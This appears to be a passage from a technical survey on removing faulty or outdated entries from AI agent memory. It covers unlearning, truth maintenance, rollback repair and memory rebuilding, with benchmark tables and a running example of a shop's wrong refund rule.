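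The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. λ sets how strongly the model forgets, and T smooths the predictions. The aim is to make the model uncertain about the unwanted content, since methods that only increase its error can leave it confidently wrong. But a model that had never seen the content would make a sensible guess from its other knowledge rather than answer at random. SBU is therefore approximate by design, and a shop that used it would still have to teach the model the 30-day rule.

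Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with eight billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The task was to forget 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. To check for traces of those questions in the weights, they ran a membership inference attack, which uses the model's errors to infer whether a question was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

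| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on other test questions | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Only memory cleaned | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Only weights changed | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both (SBU) | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both gave the best result on all three measures, although changing the weights accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on the forgotten questions. The 100 forgotten questions come from professional exams, and a medical model can answer many of them from general knowledge, so 73% accuracy doesn't mean that the model still retains 73 of them.

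On MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, the memory seems to matter much more. Deleting only the target entries left accuracy on the forgotten questions at 88.3%. Rebuilding the whole memory from the retained entries, with the weights unchanged, cut it to 72.0%, close to SBU's 71.3%. On this evidence, a clean rebuild achieved nearly all of the forgetting without any unlearning in the weights. But the comparison is hard to interpret because its caption lists 100 forgotten questions, while the paper reports the same SBU figures elsewhere for 1,000.

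### Repairing a skill stored in weights

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a faulty item and republishes repaired versions that pass its checks. In one experiment, the affected material included a skill for using software tools, stored in an adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers repaired the adapter with LUNE, an unlearning method that trains it on negative examples.

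In the table, stale use is the share of the agent's later actions that relied on invalid information. Suppression measures how completely the skill stopped reproducing the data it was supposed to forget.

| Repair | Stale use | Suppression | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Only the weights | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
| Only the memory store | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
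| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

The agent kept using the old summaries and saved procedures when only the weights were repaired. Repairing only the store removed those texts but left the skill almost unchanged. This is the best evidence for handling the two repairs together when an agent has learned from its memories, and against using unlearning as a substitute for cleaning the store. The task score deserves less weight than the other two measures because Zhao and colleagues calculated it from the number of missing and outdated items behind each task, not from whether the agent completed the task.

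Zhao and colleagues also compared LUNE with other ways of repairing the skill. Retraining on the retained data gave 91.8% suppression, compared with 86.4% for LUNE, and 92.5% of the retrained skills passed the checks, compared with 84.9% for LUNE. SBU's method for weights, which they adapted for the comparison, reached 86.9% and 83.6%. Since even retraining stayed below 100% suppression, LUNE's result is closer to the practical limit than it looks. Retraining took 8.4 times as much computing time as LUNE. That would rule it out for a full language model, but many companies could probably retrain one small adapter and get the stronger guarantee. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their approximate repairs erase data exactly.

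### AUBench: unlearning in a complete agent

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built AUBench in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* to test whether unlearning in the weights still works once the model has a memory and tools. They used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Two eight-billion-parameter models had learned the full set and then unlearned ten of the authors by the approximate methods of gradient difference, KL minimisation (which keeps the model's predictions on other data close to the original ones) and negative preference optimisation (NPO). The researchers ran each model alone, with memories in Mem0, with a search tool, and with both.

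The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on the forgotten authors. The score measures word overlap with the correct answers, so a lower score means more forgetting. Before unlearning, the model scored 43.6.

| Method | Model alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 18.3 |

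KL minimisation scored best when the researchers tested the model alone and worst when they tested the complete agent. Anyone choosing a method from tests of the model alone would have picked the wrong one for this agent. Adding memory raised the score on forgotten authors in five of the six combinations of model and method.

Lin and colleagues take the increase as a sign that memory restores access to the forgotten facts. But according to one of their captions, the memory contained no record of the forgotten author. If that's right, the agent can't have looked the facts up there. Memories of other authors may have helped it phrase its answers more like the reference answers, which would raise a score based on word overlap even if the facts were wrong. AUBench shows that results for model weights may not carry over to a complete agent, but it is weak evidence that memory brought the facts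 back.

Low scores can also be misleading. With the search tool alone, the average score on forgotten authors fell from 29.7 to 12.9, but the score on authors the models should have remembered also fell, from 34.9 to 17.3. Qwen3-8B left 24% to 58% of the questions unanswered, depending on the method. An agent that has stopped answering will pass a test that only counts leaks, so a company also has to test what the agent should still know.

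## Whether a derived memory with other support can be kept

Cascading invalidation withdraws the note n, "contact Lee by e-mail", because it derives from the faulty entry s1, even though the sound entry s2 is enough to justify it. Losing one such note matters little, but the losses add up in a larger memory. Many of the items Ameur and colleagues erased under the sound rule may have been as harmless as n.

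Keeping memories because they have other support is also risky. The summary r is also supported by the sound entries s2 and s3, but it still contains the 90-day limit. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. Requiring every ancestor of a memory to pass validation prevents damage, but it can hold back useful updates whose support nobody has confirmed. Rechecking the remaining support can release some of these updates, but this takes extra searching and checking.

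### Truth maintenance

Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem long before language models. A *truth maintenance system* records the reasons for each of a program's conclusions, so that it can withdraw the right conclusions when a premise fails. Jon Doyle described an influential version in 1979, which *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises. Each conclusion has one or more *justifications*, each listing other beliefs that must hold and, if necessary, beliefs that must not hold. The system keeps a conclusion as long as at least one of its justifications is valid.

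Suppose the shop gives n two justifications, one based on r and one on s2. When the shop withdraws s1, r and the reflection w each lose their only justification. The note n loses the justification based on r but keeps the one based on s2, so it stays.

Lineage lists everything the model read when it wrote a memory, while a justification lists premises that are sufficient by themselves to support it. The lineage of n includes both r and s2, but n has two justifications because either r or s2 is enough to support it. Software can log lineage automatically, but someone has to judge whether s2 alone is enough.

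In Zep, an old fact stays invalid after the shop deletes the entry that replaced it. Doyle's system avoids this problem with its list of beliefs that must not hold. The shop could record the 30-day rule as valid unless s1 holds, and withdrawing s1 would then restore the rule automatically.

Truth maintenance requires a reason for each belief, while a rival view in the theory of belief requires only that a belief fit with the others. That requirement would be too weak for the shop, because the 90-day limit fits with a refund paid on day 25.

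De Kleer's own version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. In an agent's memory, the assumptions would be source entries. For each justification of a conclusion, the system merges one set from each premise's label, in every possible combination. It then drops any set that contains a smaller set in the same label.

| Item | Sets of source entries from which it follows |
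|---|---|
| r | {s1, s2, s3} |
| w | {s0, s1, s2, s3} |
| n | {s2} |

The justification of n through r gives {s1, s2, s3}, and the one through s2 gives {s2}. The system drops the larger set because it contains {s2} and so adds nothing. To withdraw s1, the shop ignores every set that contains s1. This leaves r and w with no support, while n still has {s2}. If Lee asks for e-mail again in a later message, s4, the label of n becomes {s2}, {s4}, and the shop could withdraw either message and still keep the note. Because the test only compares sets, the shop can see what it would lose before it withdraws anything.

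De Kleer's system also stores sets of assumptions that contradict each other and never combines them. If the shop marks s1 and the correction c as contradictory, the agent can't use both to justify a new rule, such as a 90-day limit for loyal customers.

These systems work with symbols and fixed rules, whereas an agent's memories are sentences. *PACMI* (2026), which presents its method as truth maintenance for agent memory, uses a language model to infer how new evidence relates to stored memories, within fixed constraints. It marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, because they may still correctly answer questions about the past. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract the justifications from dialogue, with access to only part of the memory store. The system may therefore withdraw a good note if the model misses its link to a sound entry,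 or keep a bad note if the model misses its link to the faulty one.

### Deleting too much and restoring some of it

Databases have a similar problem when they store query results for reuse, because some of those results may no longer be correct after the underlying data change. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presents two ways to update them.

The example in their paper, reprinted in Gupta and Mumick's *Materialized Views*, can be read as a small rail network. Direct trains run from a to b, b to c, b to e, a to d and d to c. The database stores every trip that takes exactly two trains, which gives a to c and a to e. Passengers from a can reach c through b or d, but e only through b. If the train from a to b stops running, the database has to remove the trip to e and keep the trip to c.

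The *counting* method stores the number of ways to derive each result, here 2 for the trip to c and 1 for the trip to e. Losing the train from a to b reduces each count by one. The database removes the trip to e because its count is now zero.

The *delete-and-rederive* method stores no counts. It first removes every result that has at least one derivation through the lost train, which includes both trips. It then looks for other derivations in the remaining data and restores the trip to c, which can still be made through d. Finally, it adds any results that the change has made possible.

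In the refund example, this method would withdraw s1, r, w and n, then restore n because s2 still supports it. The later Backward/Forward algorithm, described in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017), looks for other derivations before deleting anything, which avoids deleting results only to restore them. Withdrawing first is safer for an agent that is serving customers, because the agent can't use a doubtful memory while the shop is checking it.

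A database can rerun its query and get exactly the same result. *MemShift* (2026) attributes the success of invalidation in databases to this deterministic rebuild. A language model may produce different text each time, so a team that wants to restore a derived memory should bring back the stored text instead of asking the model to regenerate it.

### Notes that support each other

Checking for other support goes wrong when two memories support each other. Suppose the agent uses s1 to write note x, "our returns policy is generous", and then uses x to write note y, "customers choose us for our generous returns". Later it revises x and cites y as further evidence.

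The note x now has two supports, s1 and y, and y's only support is x. If the shop withdraws s1 and subtracts one from x's count, both notes have a count of 1. Neither count is zero, so both notes stay, although nothing outside the pair supports them.

Gupta and colleagues recommend counting only for queries without recursion, whose results can't feed back into themselves. Delete-and-rederive handles the circle correctly because it removes s1, x and y together and then looks for support in what remains. Neither x nor y comes back, since each could be restored only if the other already had been. Doyle's system explicitly rules out circular support. In de Kleer's version, two conclusions that justify only each other have empty labels, because no assumption supports either.

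An agent that never changes its notes can't create such a circle, since each note can cite only older ones. Circles can arise in systems like A-MEM, where the model rewrites old notes in light of new ones. Storing each rewrite as a new memory with its own lineage prevents them. The revised x then descends from y, y from the original x, and the original x from s1, so the closure of s1 contains all three.

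The procedure for Synchronized Backflow Unlearning also relies on reference counts, so circular notes could survive there too. Ordinary bugs can also make counts wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two faults in a system that merges an agent's lessons into guidelines. An early merging step silently dropped the support counts, and separate code counted an item twice whenever the model repeated that item's number within one merge. A doubled count could keep a note in memory after its only real support had gone. An automatic test now checks whether merging preserves the support information.

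Some circular support does not appear in the lineage. For example, the customer's message "you told me I had 90 days" only repeats what the agent said. The audit method in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) does not count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history, but this precaution would not exclude the customer's message, which is a source entry. Someone has to read the message and recognise that the number came from the agent.

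### Dependency-guided rollback repair

Wang and colleagues, who built the 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support, also developed dependency-guided rollback repair, a method for repairing an agent after a wrong answer. It combines tracing, a support check and replay. It needs a record of the failed run and a list of the faulty memories, which it does not identify itself.

1. **Graph.** The software connects user messages, memories and the steps of the run, such as claims, plans, tool calls and memory writes. It draws the connections from identifiers that the agent recorded during the run.
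2. **Tracing.** Starting from the step that wrote the faulty memory, it follows the connections forward and collects everything they reach. An item that merely came later is not included.
3. **Support check.** It looks for collected items that also rest on evidence outside the affected part of the graph.
4. **Plan.** It deletes the listed faulty memories and decides which other memories to quarantine and which steps to run again.
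5. **Replay.** It runs the chosen steps in their original order with the repaired memory. If a tool result is no longer reliable, it calls the tool again. Finally, the agent writes a new answer.

Let F be the faulty memories and A₀ everything that tracing reached. For a claim, plan, answer or memory-changing step v, the support check is:

v is supported if at least one item p that it directly rests on is outside F ∪ A₀ and is not a user message.

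Wang and colleagues exclude user messages from the first rule because a request starts a step but doesn't verify it. For a derived memory, the software traces the lineage back and looks for at least one sound starting point, which can be an original memory, an unaffected tool result or, in this case, a user message. An affected item that passes can't support another affected item, which prevents circular support.

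In one test case that resembles the shop's problem, a summary correctly stated that an order had shipped and that the refund window was 30 days, but an update wrongly changed the window to 45 days. Tracing from the update reached 21 items. The software deleted the incorrect summary, kept four affected memories that had other support, and ran the update again. The new summary gave the window as 30 days.

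### Results on the 150 cases

The main comparison used GPT-4o. In the strongest competing method, a language model judge read the failed run and chose what to delete and repeat. A repair succeeded if the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the faulty ones. To measure recurrence, the researchers loaded the repaired memory from each successful case into a fresh agent and asked the last question again.

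| Repair | Correct after repair | Recurrence | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Model as judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 98.6% | 6.5 |
| Rollback repair with wider replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

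Rollback repair produced the right answer more often than the judge and used fewer model calls, but more of its repairs failed when the agent used the memory again. Based on the percentages, about 94 of the 150 cases were right both initially and on reuse with rollback repair, compared with 102 with the judge. Wider replay, which repeated nearly every repeatable step, reached about 117 but used roughly four times as many model calls as the standard version. For an organization that will keep using its memory, these totals matter more than first-answer accuracy.

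About 25 of the 34 recurrences came from stale records. The method fixed the answer in 94.1% of stale-record cases, but the failure returned in 78.1% of the ones it had fixed. Corrupted values never came back. One possible reason is that deleting a stale record doesn't supply the newer fact that should have replaced it, and the test also counts a missing fact as a recurrence.

The gap in recurrence may also depend on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, rollback repair and the judge fixed almost the same share of cases (73.3% and 74.0%), and recurrence was slightly lower with rollback repair (9.1% against 10.8%). With Qwen3.6-27B, rollback repair fixed more cases (66.0% against 61.3%) and had much lower recurrence (6.1% against 19.6%). Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

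The researchers also adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a collection of long agent histories, and planted several faults in most of them. Rollback repair fixed 68.0%, with a recurrence of 5.9%. The judge fixed 26.0%, and a method that picks the most likely faulty step and replays from there fixed 54.0%. Rollback repair therefore seems useful for correcting a failed answer in several settings.

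### What the support check lets through

These results provide much less evidence about derived memories. Tracing found 143 of them in the 150 cases, and 141 passed the support check. The software didn't quarantine any. Repairing the memory store mainly meant deleting the faulty memories on the list and repeating the steps that had written them.

So many passed partly because the check is deliberately lenient. It requires only one sound source, even if that source supports only part of the text. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets a destination and a budget. If the plan cites one unaffected source for the destination, the check keeps the whole plan, including a budget that may come from the faulty memory.

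In the refund example, the check would correctly keep n because of s2. It would also keep r, because s2 and s3 are sound, and w, because it derives from the same entries and from q. The erroneous 90-day limit would remain in both r and w. The shop could prevent this by listing r and w as faulty at the start, but it would first have to find the error in them, which is what it wanted the support check to do.

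A derived memory that fails the check may stay active. The software quarantines it only if it contains a number, identifier, date or status term that appears in a faulty memory but in no sound active memory or sound parent. The sentence "our returns policy is more generous than our competitors'" contains none of these, so the software would not quarantine it. A memory written from the customer's message about 90 days could also pass, because a user message counts as a sound starting point for derived memories.

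The benchmark also gives little evidence that the check is worth having. Removing it lowered the share of sound memories kept only from 100% to 98.6%, and four more cases were answered correctly. The check did save some model calls. A better test would need many derived memories that mix sound and faulty content, with each part labeled.

If a repair misses a derived memory, the error can return. In one travel case, a record from another user said that a flight was with Qantas, when the customer had booked with ANA, and the agent's flight summary then repeated the mistake. The judge's repair corrected the answer but left the summary in memory, and the error came back. Rollback repair also replaced the summary.

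### Checking each claim in a summary

The support check treats a text as one unit, but a summary usually makes several claims. Suppose r reads: "Refunds are allowed for 90 days. Lee prefers e-mail. The shop paid a refund on day 25, with most of the refund period still left." Checked separately, the claims have different support:

| Claim in r | Sound support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are allowed for 90 days | none | remove |
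| Lee prefers e-mail | s2 | keep |
| The shop paid a refund on day 25 | s3 | keep |
| Most of the refund period was still left | none | remove |

The last claim is true for a 90-day limit but false for a 30-day one, where only five days were left. A search for "90 days" would miss it because it doesn't mention that number. A check that accepted s3 as support for the whole sentence would also miss it, because the claim shares that sentence with a true statement.

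*Memory Is a Derivation* sets the right standard for such a check, which is that the earlier history must support the full meaning of a memory. It tests each memory first against the passages the writer cited, then against a wider part of the history from before the memory was written. A memory that fails the first test but passes the second was sound and only had incomplete citations. If the agent had cited only r when it wrote n, the wider search could still find s2. For a purge, the shop would also have to exclude s1 and everything derived from it from that search. The search also shouldn't be limited to the sources closest in meaning, because lineage restricted to such sources missed secrets in longer summaries.

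The check can be limited to part of the memory store. *TRACE* (2026) first draws up a broad list of possible conflicts, then has a verifier check each pair against the original observations. Sharing a topic isn't enough to create a conflict. A later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. In a purge, lineage could supply the broad list, and a claim-by-claim check could then determine which memories to restore.

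Recording the support for individual claims from the start would make this easier. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) links conclusions in a conversation to the premises behind them. When a premise fails, its verifier finds every claim recorded as depending on that premise and leaves the others alone. It misses any dependency that wasn't recorded. An agent that stores one short fact per memory gets some of the same benefit, because a faulty claim is less likely to share a memory with a sound one.

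A mixed summary can't stay as it is, even if most of its claims pass. The shop has to rewrite r without the two unsupported claims, which leaves roughly what a rebuild from s2 and s3 would produce. MemoRepair similarly rebuilds withdrawn memories from their remaining support. Keeping the original text makes sense only when every claim in it has enough support outside the closure, as with n.

Even then, the strict rule gives a guarantee that a support check can't. The sentence about Lee is true, but s1 could still have influenced whether the agent wrote it down. For an accidental error in a refund rule, that influence is harmless. But if an attacker planted s1, it could have led the agent to remember some true facts and ignore others, and checking whether each remaining claim is true wouldn't reveal what was missing.

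## Whether a rebuilt memory can be trusted

The main objection to rebuilding a memory is that it can replace a known error with one that nobody has noticed yet. After the shop withdraws the mixed summary r, it has its agent write a new one. Unlike a database that reruns a query, a language model can summarise the same messages differently each time, so the new summary may contain a mistake that the old one didn't have. The shop may also have switched models since Monday, deleted some of the messages, or received new ones from customers who believed the 90-day rule.

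### Why the same prompt can give a different summary

Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable next word, but the output can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two words are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after it may change. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept a prompt the same and changed only the other requests in the batch, and just 52.6% of the pairs of outputs matched.

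Server operators can prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Qi and colleagues propose keeping the shape of the batch fixed, and one version of their method added less than 1% to response times. A company that rents its model usually can't install either.

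Repeatable output matters less for a new summary than for the exact replay of Yao and colleagues, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. But variation makes comparisons harder. When *MemShift* fed the same records to Mem0 twice, 21.5% to 23.6% of the answers changed. A shop that compares its agent's answers before and after a rebuild will probably see many differences unrelated to the refund rule.

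### Noticing a change and repairing it

*MemShift* also tests how often a rebuilt value is correct. Each test world covers twelve months of an invented person's e-mails, messages, calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. The agent derives 48 values from these records. It can read 42 of them, such as a friend's employer or a task's due date, from the records themselves. The other six depend on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" is someone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

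After nine months, the researchers copy the world and change one thing in each copy: they revise some records, delete some, or change some of the definitions. Ordinary code works out the correct values, so no model has to judge the answers. Let m be the share of changed values that the memory fails to notice, g the share of rebuilt values that are correct, and a the share of unnoticed ones that are correct anyway. Then:

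accuracy on changed values = (1 − m) × g + m × a

After a change of definitions, a memory that did not check for outdated values (m = 1) got 7.5% of the changed definition-based values right. Another memory detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to recompute the values, but got 6.7% right. Detecting the changes did not improve accuracy because the model was so bad at recomputing the values.

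The table gives the share of changed values that were correct after a rebuild by Qwen or by exact code.

| What changed | Kind of value | Rebuilt by the model | Recomputed by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records revised | read from records | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| Records revised | based on a definition | 16.3% | 99.7% |
| Records deleted | read from records | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Records deleted | based on a definition | 11.8% | 100% |

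The figures include Qwen's mistakes in reading correct entries, which is partly why even code scores below 100% for values read from records. Three other open-weight models had the same weakness, and none of the four correctly rebuilt more than 25% of the definition-based values.

Stronger models do much better if they see enough of the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt 50.0% of the definition-based values correctly from a 6,000-token selection of records and 91.8% from all the relevant records, compared with 97.3% for code. Reading all the relevant records took up to 44,357 tokens per value. Qwen reached only 7.1% with every record, so missing evidence wasn't its main problem.

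On these results, a model should usually be able to rebuild a summary like r correctly, since r restates single messages. If the reflection w says that most refunds fall in the first month, the shop should use code to count them. A model can write that code. When Qwen wrote a short program for each definition, the share of correct values after records were revised rose from 16.3% to 73.6%. After deletions, though, its programs did 15.1 percentage points worse than Qwen did without them on values read from records, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed. A purge is a deletion, so any such program must first check that the record still exists.

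### When a different model does the rebuilding

The shop's restored agent may run on a different model from the one that wrote r. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, write notes on 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions from both sets of notes.

| Model answering | From its own notes | From the other model's notes |
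|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |

Both models did better with Qwen's notes. In an earlier check, those notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Changing the writer can therefore improve or damage a rebuilt memory, so the shop should test the specific change it plans. When the models filled in records with fixed fields instead of writing free text, changing the writer made almost no difference, but Goyal and Ray had designed those fields to fit the test data.

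*MemShift* found less damage from a change of writer. In three switches between models of the Qwen family or close relatives, the new model rebuilt 2,446 previously correct values. Only 41 became wrong, and 32 of those were based on definitions.

Goyal and Ray recommend recording the model, prompt and encoder behind each memory, because this makes later failures easier to explain. They didn't measure the benefit, but the record adds only a few fields per memory. The shop still couldn't rerun a model that its provider has retired, but it could use the record to find every summary that a bad release produced, including those that distorted accurate messages and so have no faulty source entry.

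The encoder matters even when the text is correct. If the shop embeds its three new memories with a newer encoder and leaves the rest of the index alone, the index will contain embeddings from two encoders, which can't be properly compared. Goyal and Ray gained 11.9 percentage points in answer accuracy when they upgraded the encoder for all entries, but only 5.0 when they upgraded it for half. The software reported no error, because both encoders produced lists of 1,024 numbers. The shop should use the old encoder for the new texts or recompute the whole index, which cost about 1.3 cents per history in Goyal and Ray's study.

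### Editing the old summary or starting again

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give reasons against keeping r and having the model change only the wrong parts. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. GPT-5.4 wrote general lessons from correct solutions and kept updating those lessons.

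The model could solve 33 puzzles without memory, averaging 58.5% on them over ten runs. With memory, it averaged 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The model did worse with the lessons in memory than without them, even though every solution behind those lessons was correct.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Over ten runs, it solved 70.0% of them when it had written its lessons from all the solutions at once, and 55.8% when it had updated them one puzzle at a time. Part of the drop from 100% is probably chance, because the researchers chose only puzzles that the model had just solved. The gap between the two methods is better evidence, and it favours writing the lessons once from all the sources.

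Zhang and colleagues then restricted what the model could do at each update. These are the results on a separate set of test puzzles after 400 updates, one for each new solution:

| What the memory contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could see and rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could see and add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could see, add to and delete | 64.0% |
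| Lessons that it could add to without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The raw solutions, as code | 76.6% |

For the shop, editing r corresponds to the second row. Rebuilding without r in the prompt is closest to the fifth row, because the model can't copy an old mistake that isn't there. Deleting lessons did no harm in this experiment.

The comparison has limits. The lessons were advice on solving puzzles, and a short fact such as a refund limit may survive rewriting better. Hiding the old lessons no longer helped when the model processed eight solutions at a time. Hiding them also left many duplicates, which eventually filled the model's context window. The gap between the last two rows may partly reflect the format, since raw solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4%.

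Stronger models only partly avoided the decline. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent with full control of its memory, scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory. A shop doesn't rewrite r hundreds of times for one purge, but many agents update their summaries after every conversation. Each purge of those summaries should start from the sources, or errors from earlier rewrites will stay in the text.

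### Answering from the sources

An agent that reads the original messages for each question needs no rebuilt summary. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compares this approach with repairing memory, using hospital records and two models with seven billion parameters. The agent listed a patient's medicines, then listed them again after the hospital withdrew a pharmacy record that belonged to someone else. The table covers 20 patients and counts all the tokens used, including those for building the memory initially.

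| Method | Correct lists, Qwen | Correct lists, Mistral | Tokens, Qwen | Tokens, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current documents again | 18 | 14 | 1,827 | 2,018 |
| Rebuild all memories | 18 | 16 | 9,717 | 11,607 |
| Rebuild only the affected memories | 17 | 16 | 7,375 | 8,676 |

No method listed the withdrawn medicine. Rereading the documents was about as accurate as using the repaired memories and cost roughly a quarter as much as the cheaper repair. But the documents were only a few hundred tokens long, shorter than the facts and summaries the models wrote about them.

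Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding irrelevant documents. Memory now became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 further questions, partly because many extractions had hit their length limit and left material out. Reading only the pharmacy documents was still cheapest, at about 5% of the cost of rereading everything.

In another test, the hospital doubled the dose of one medicine in its records. Rereading gave the new dose for all 13 patients with both models, while rebuilt memories gave it for only eight or nine. In all 18 failures, the new dose was in the prompt but the model left it out of the list, so a correct memory can still lead to a wrong answer. A follow-up with 19 other patients didn't confirm the advantage of rereading, because none of its four planned tests reached statistical significance.

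If a shop has years of messages, its agent has to search them instead of rereading them all. *MemShift* tested an agent that stored no derived values and ran a keyword search for every question. After deletions, this agent got 71.3% of the changed values right, about the same as the best stored memory (73.1%), which had exact code for its repairs. The search agent did better on values read from records (85.9% against 67.5%), but much worse after a change of definitions (25.3% against 91.6%). Before any change, it was 25.8 percentage points less accurate than the stored memory, which used 3.64 times as many tokens.

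The shop's agent could therefore look up Lee's preference and the refund limit in the source entries instead of using r. Reflections are harder to replace this way because they combine many messages that a single search may not find.

### Checking new text before the agent uses it

A company can also hold back each rebuilt memory until it passes a check against the sources, as MemoRepair does. This takes some extra computing for each one. A check can reject a wrong value without supplying the right one. In *MemShift*, adding a check with no way to correct rejected values lowered the accuracy of rebuilt definition-based values by 10.9 percentage points after records were revised.

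Checks also reject some good text. After a switch to a similar model, 95.5% of previously correct free-text values stayed correct without the check, but only 85.1% did with the check and exact code, because the check rejected some paraphrases. For the shop, a missing summary is still safer than a wrong one, as long as the agent can search the source entries. Rejected text should go to a person or back to the model, with the sources but without the old summary.

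### Messages that the fault has shaped

Checking a rebuilt memory against its sources can't help when the sources repeat the fault, as in the customer's message about being promised 90 days. True records can also mislead. If customers returned shoes after 60 days because the agent had told them they could, a new reflection might correctly note that many customers return shoes late, and the shop could then plan for a habit that the fault created.

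Neither *MemShift* nor Chu measures this effect, because their records stay the same whatever the agent says. The shop can list the conversations in which the agent's prompt contained s1 or something derived from it, and have a person review those customers' later messages. It should keep the message about 90 days as evidence of what the agent promised, but leave it out when the agent writes about the refund policy. The review will take staff time and can still miss a customer who heard about the 90 days from a friend.

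### Rebuilding r when s3 has expired

Suppose the shop deletes source entries after a month, and s3, the record of the refund on day 25, is gone before anyone finds the error. In Goyal and Ray's tests, rewriting notes without the original history did not restore 90% of the accuracy of fresh notes in any of the 48 cases. With the history, Qwen reached that target in 34 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama reached it in none, because it hit its output limit every time. Keeping the sources therefore helps only if the model can process them within its output limit. Keeping them also creates a privacy risk, so Goyal and Ray suggest an encrypted copy with limited access and a fixed deletion schedule.

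The shop's case is a little better than theirs, because r still mentions the refund. The agent could rewrite r without the 90-day rule, but it might keep the claim that most of the refund period was left on day 25. The new text would also be derived from s1, so it wouldn't have the guarantee of a clean rebuild.

A rewrite from s2 and the correction c avoids both problems: "Lee prefers e-mail. Refunds are allowed for 30 days." But it omits the refund on day 25, so an agent that reads it might conclude that the shop never paid one. The shop should therefore mark the summary as incomplete and look for the payment elsewhere. Its accounts probably still show the refund, and if they do, the shop can store that record as a new source entry and have the agent write the summary from s2, c and the new entry. If they don't, the shop can keep r where only staff can read it.

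## How much to rebuild, and in what order

The shop has three texts to rewrite after purging one refund rule. At a larger company, a bad release that ran for a week could leave thousands, and each rewrite takes a model call, a check and sometimes staff time. Many of the texts could stay withdrawn without anyone missing them. MemoRepair (Zhao et al., May 2026) combines withdrawal and rebuilding in one procedure and includes a rule for choosing which memories are worth rebuilding.

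### Withdrawing first, then repairing in order

The procedure starts when someone deletes a source, corrects it, or changes a tool so that saved instructions for it no longer work (a "migration"). It then has five steps:

1. The software follows the lineage and withdraws everything derived from the source before any repair begins.
2. It gives each withdrawn item a repair mode, because no single method can repair a summary, a cached tool result, a saved procedure and a skill stored in weights.
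3. It rebuilds the items in dependency order. A new version may draw on sound sources and on items that the software has already repaired, but not on withdrawn originals.
4. It checks each new version.
5. It returns a new version to use only if that version passed and the software has also repaired every withdrawn item that it depends on.

In the shop's rebuild, w′ and n′ have to wait for r′ but not for each other, so the agent can write them at the same time. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) measured this kind of work in tests where an agent had to recompute a lost intermediate result. The work equalled the number of items to recompute, counting each item once even if several others needed it. It averaged 13 items when they formed a simple chain and 45 when they had many connections. If the agent can compute several items at once, the waiting time depends only on the longest chain, which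 is two rounds for the shop.

Withdrawing everything first slows the repair. When Zhao and colleagues left the old items available, the repair took only about half as long, but the agent could use every affected item until the repair was over. The shop can accept a short time without the withdrawn items, because its agent can search the source entries in the meantime.

The check in step 4 works better if it covers both the format and whether the agent's tasks still work. A check of the format alone let through 88.6% of the faulty versions, and a check of the tasks alone let through 29.8%. The combined check let through none, though Zhao and colleagues add that an item can pass every check and still be wrong in a later situation.

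### Choosing what to rebuild

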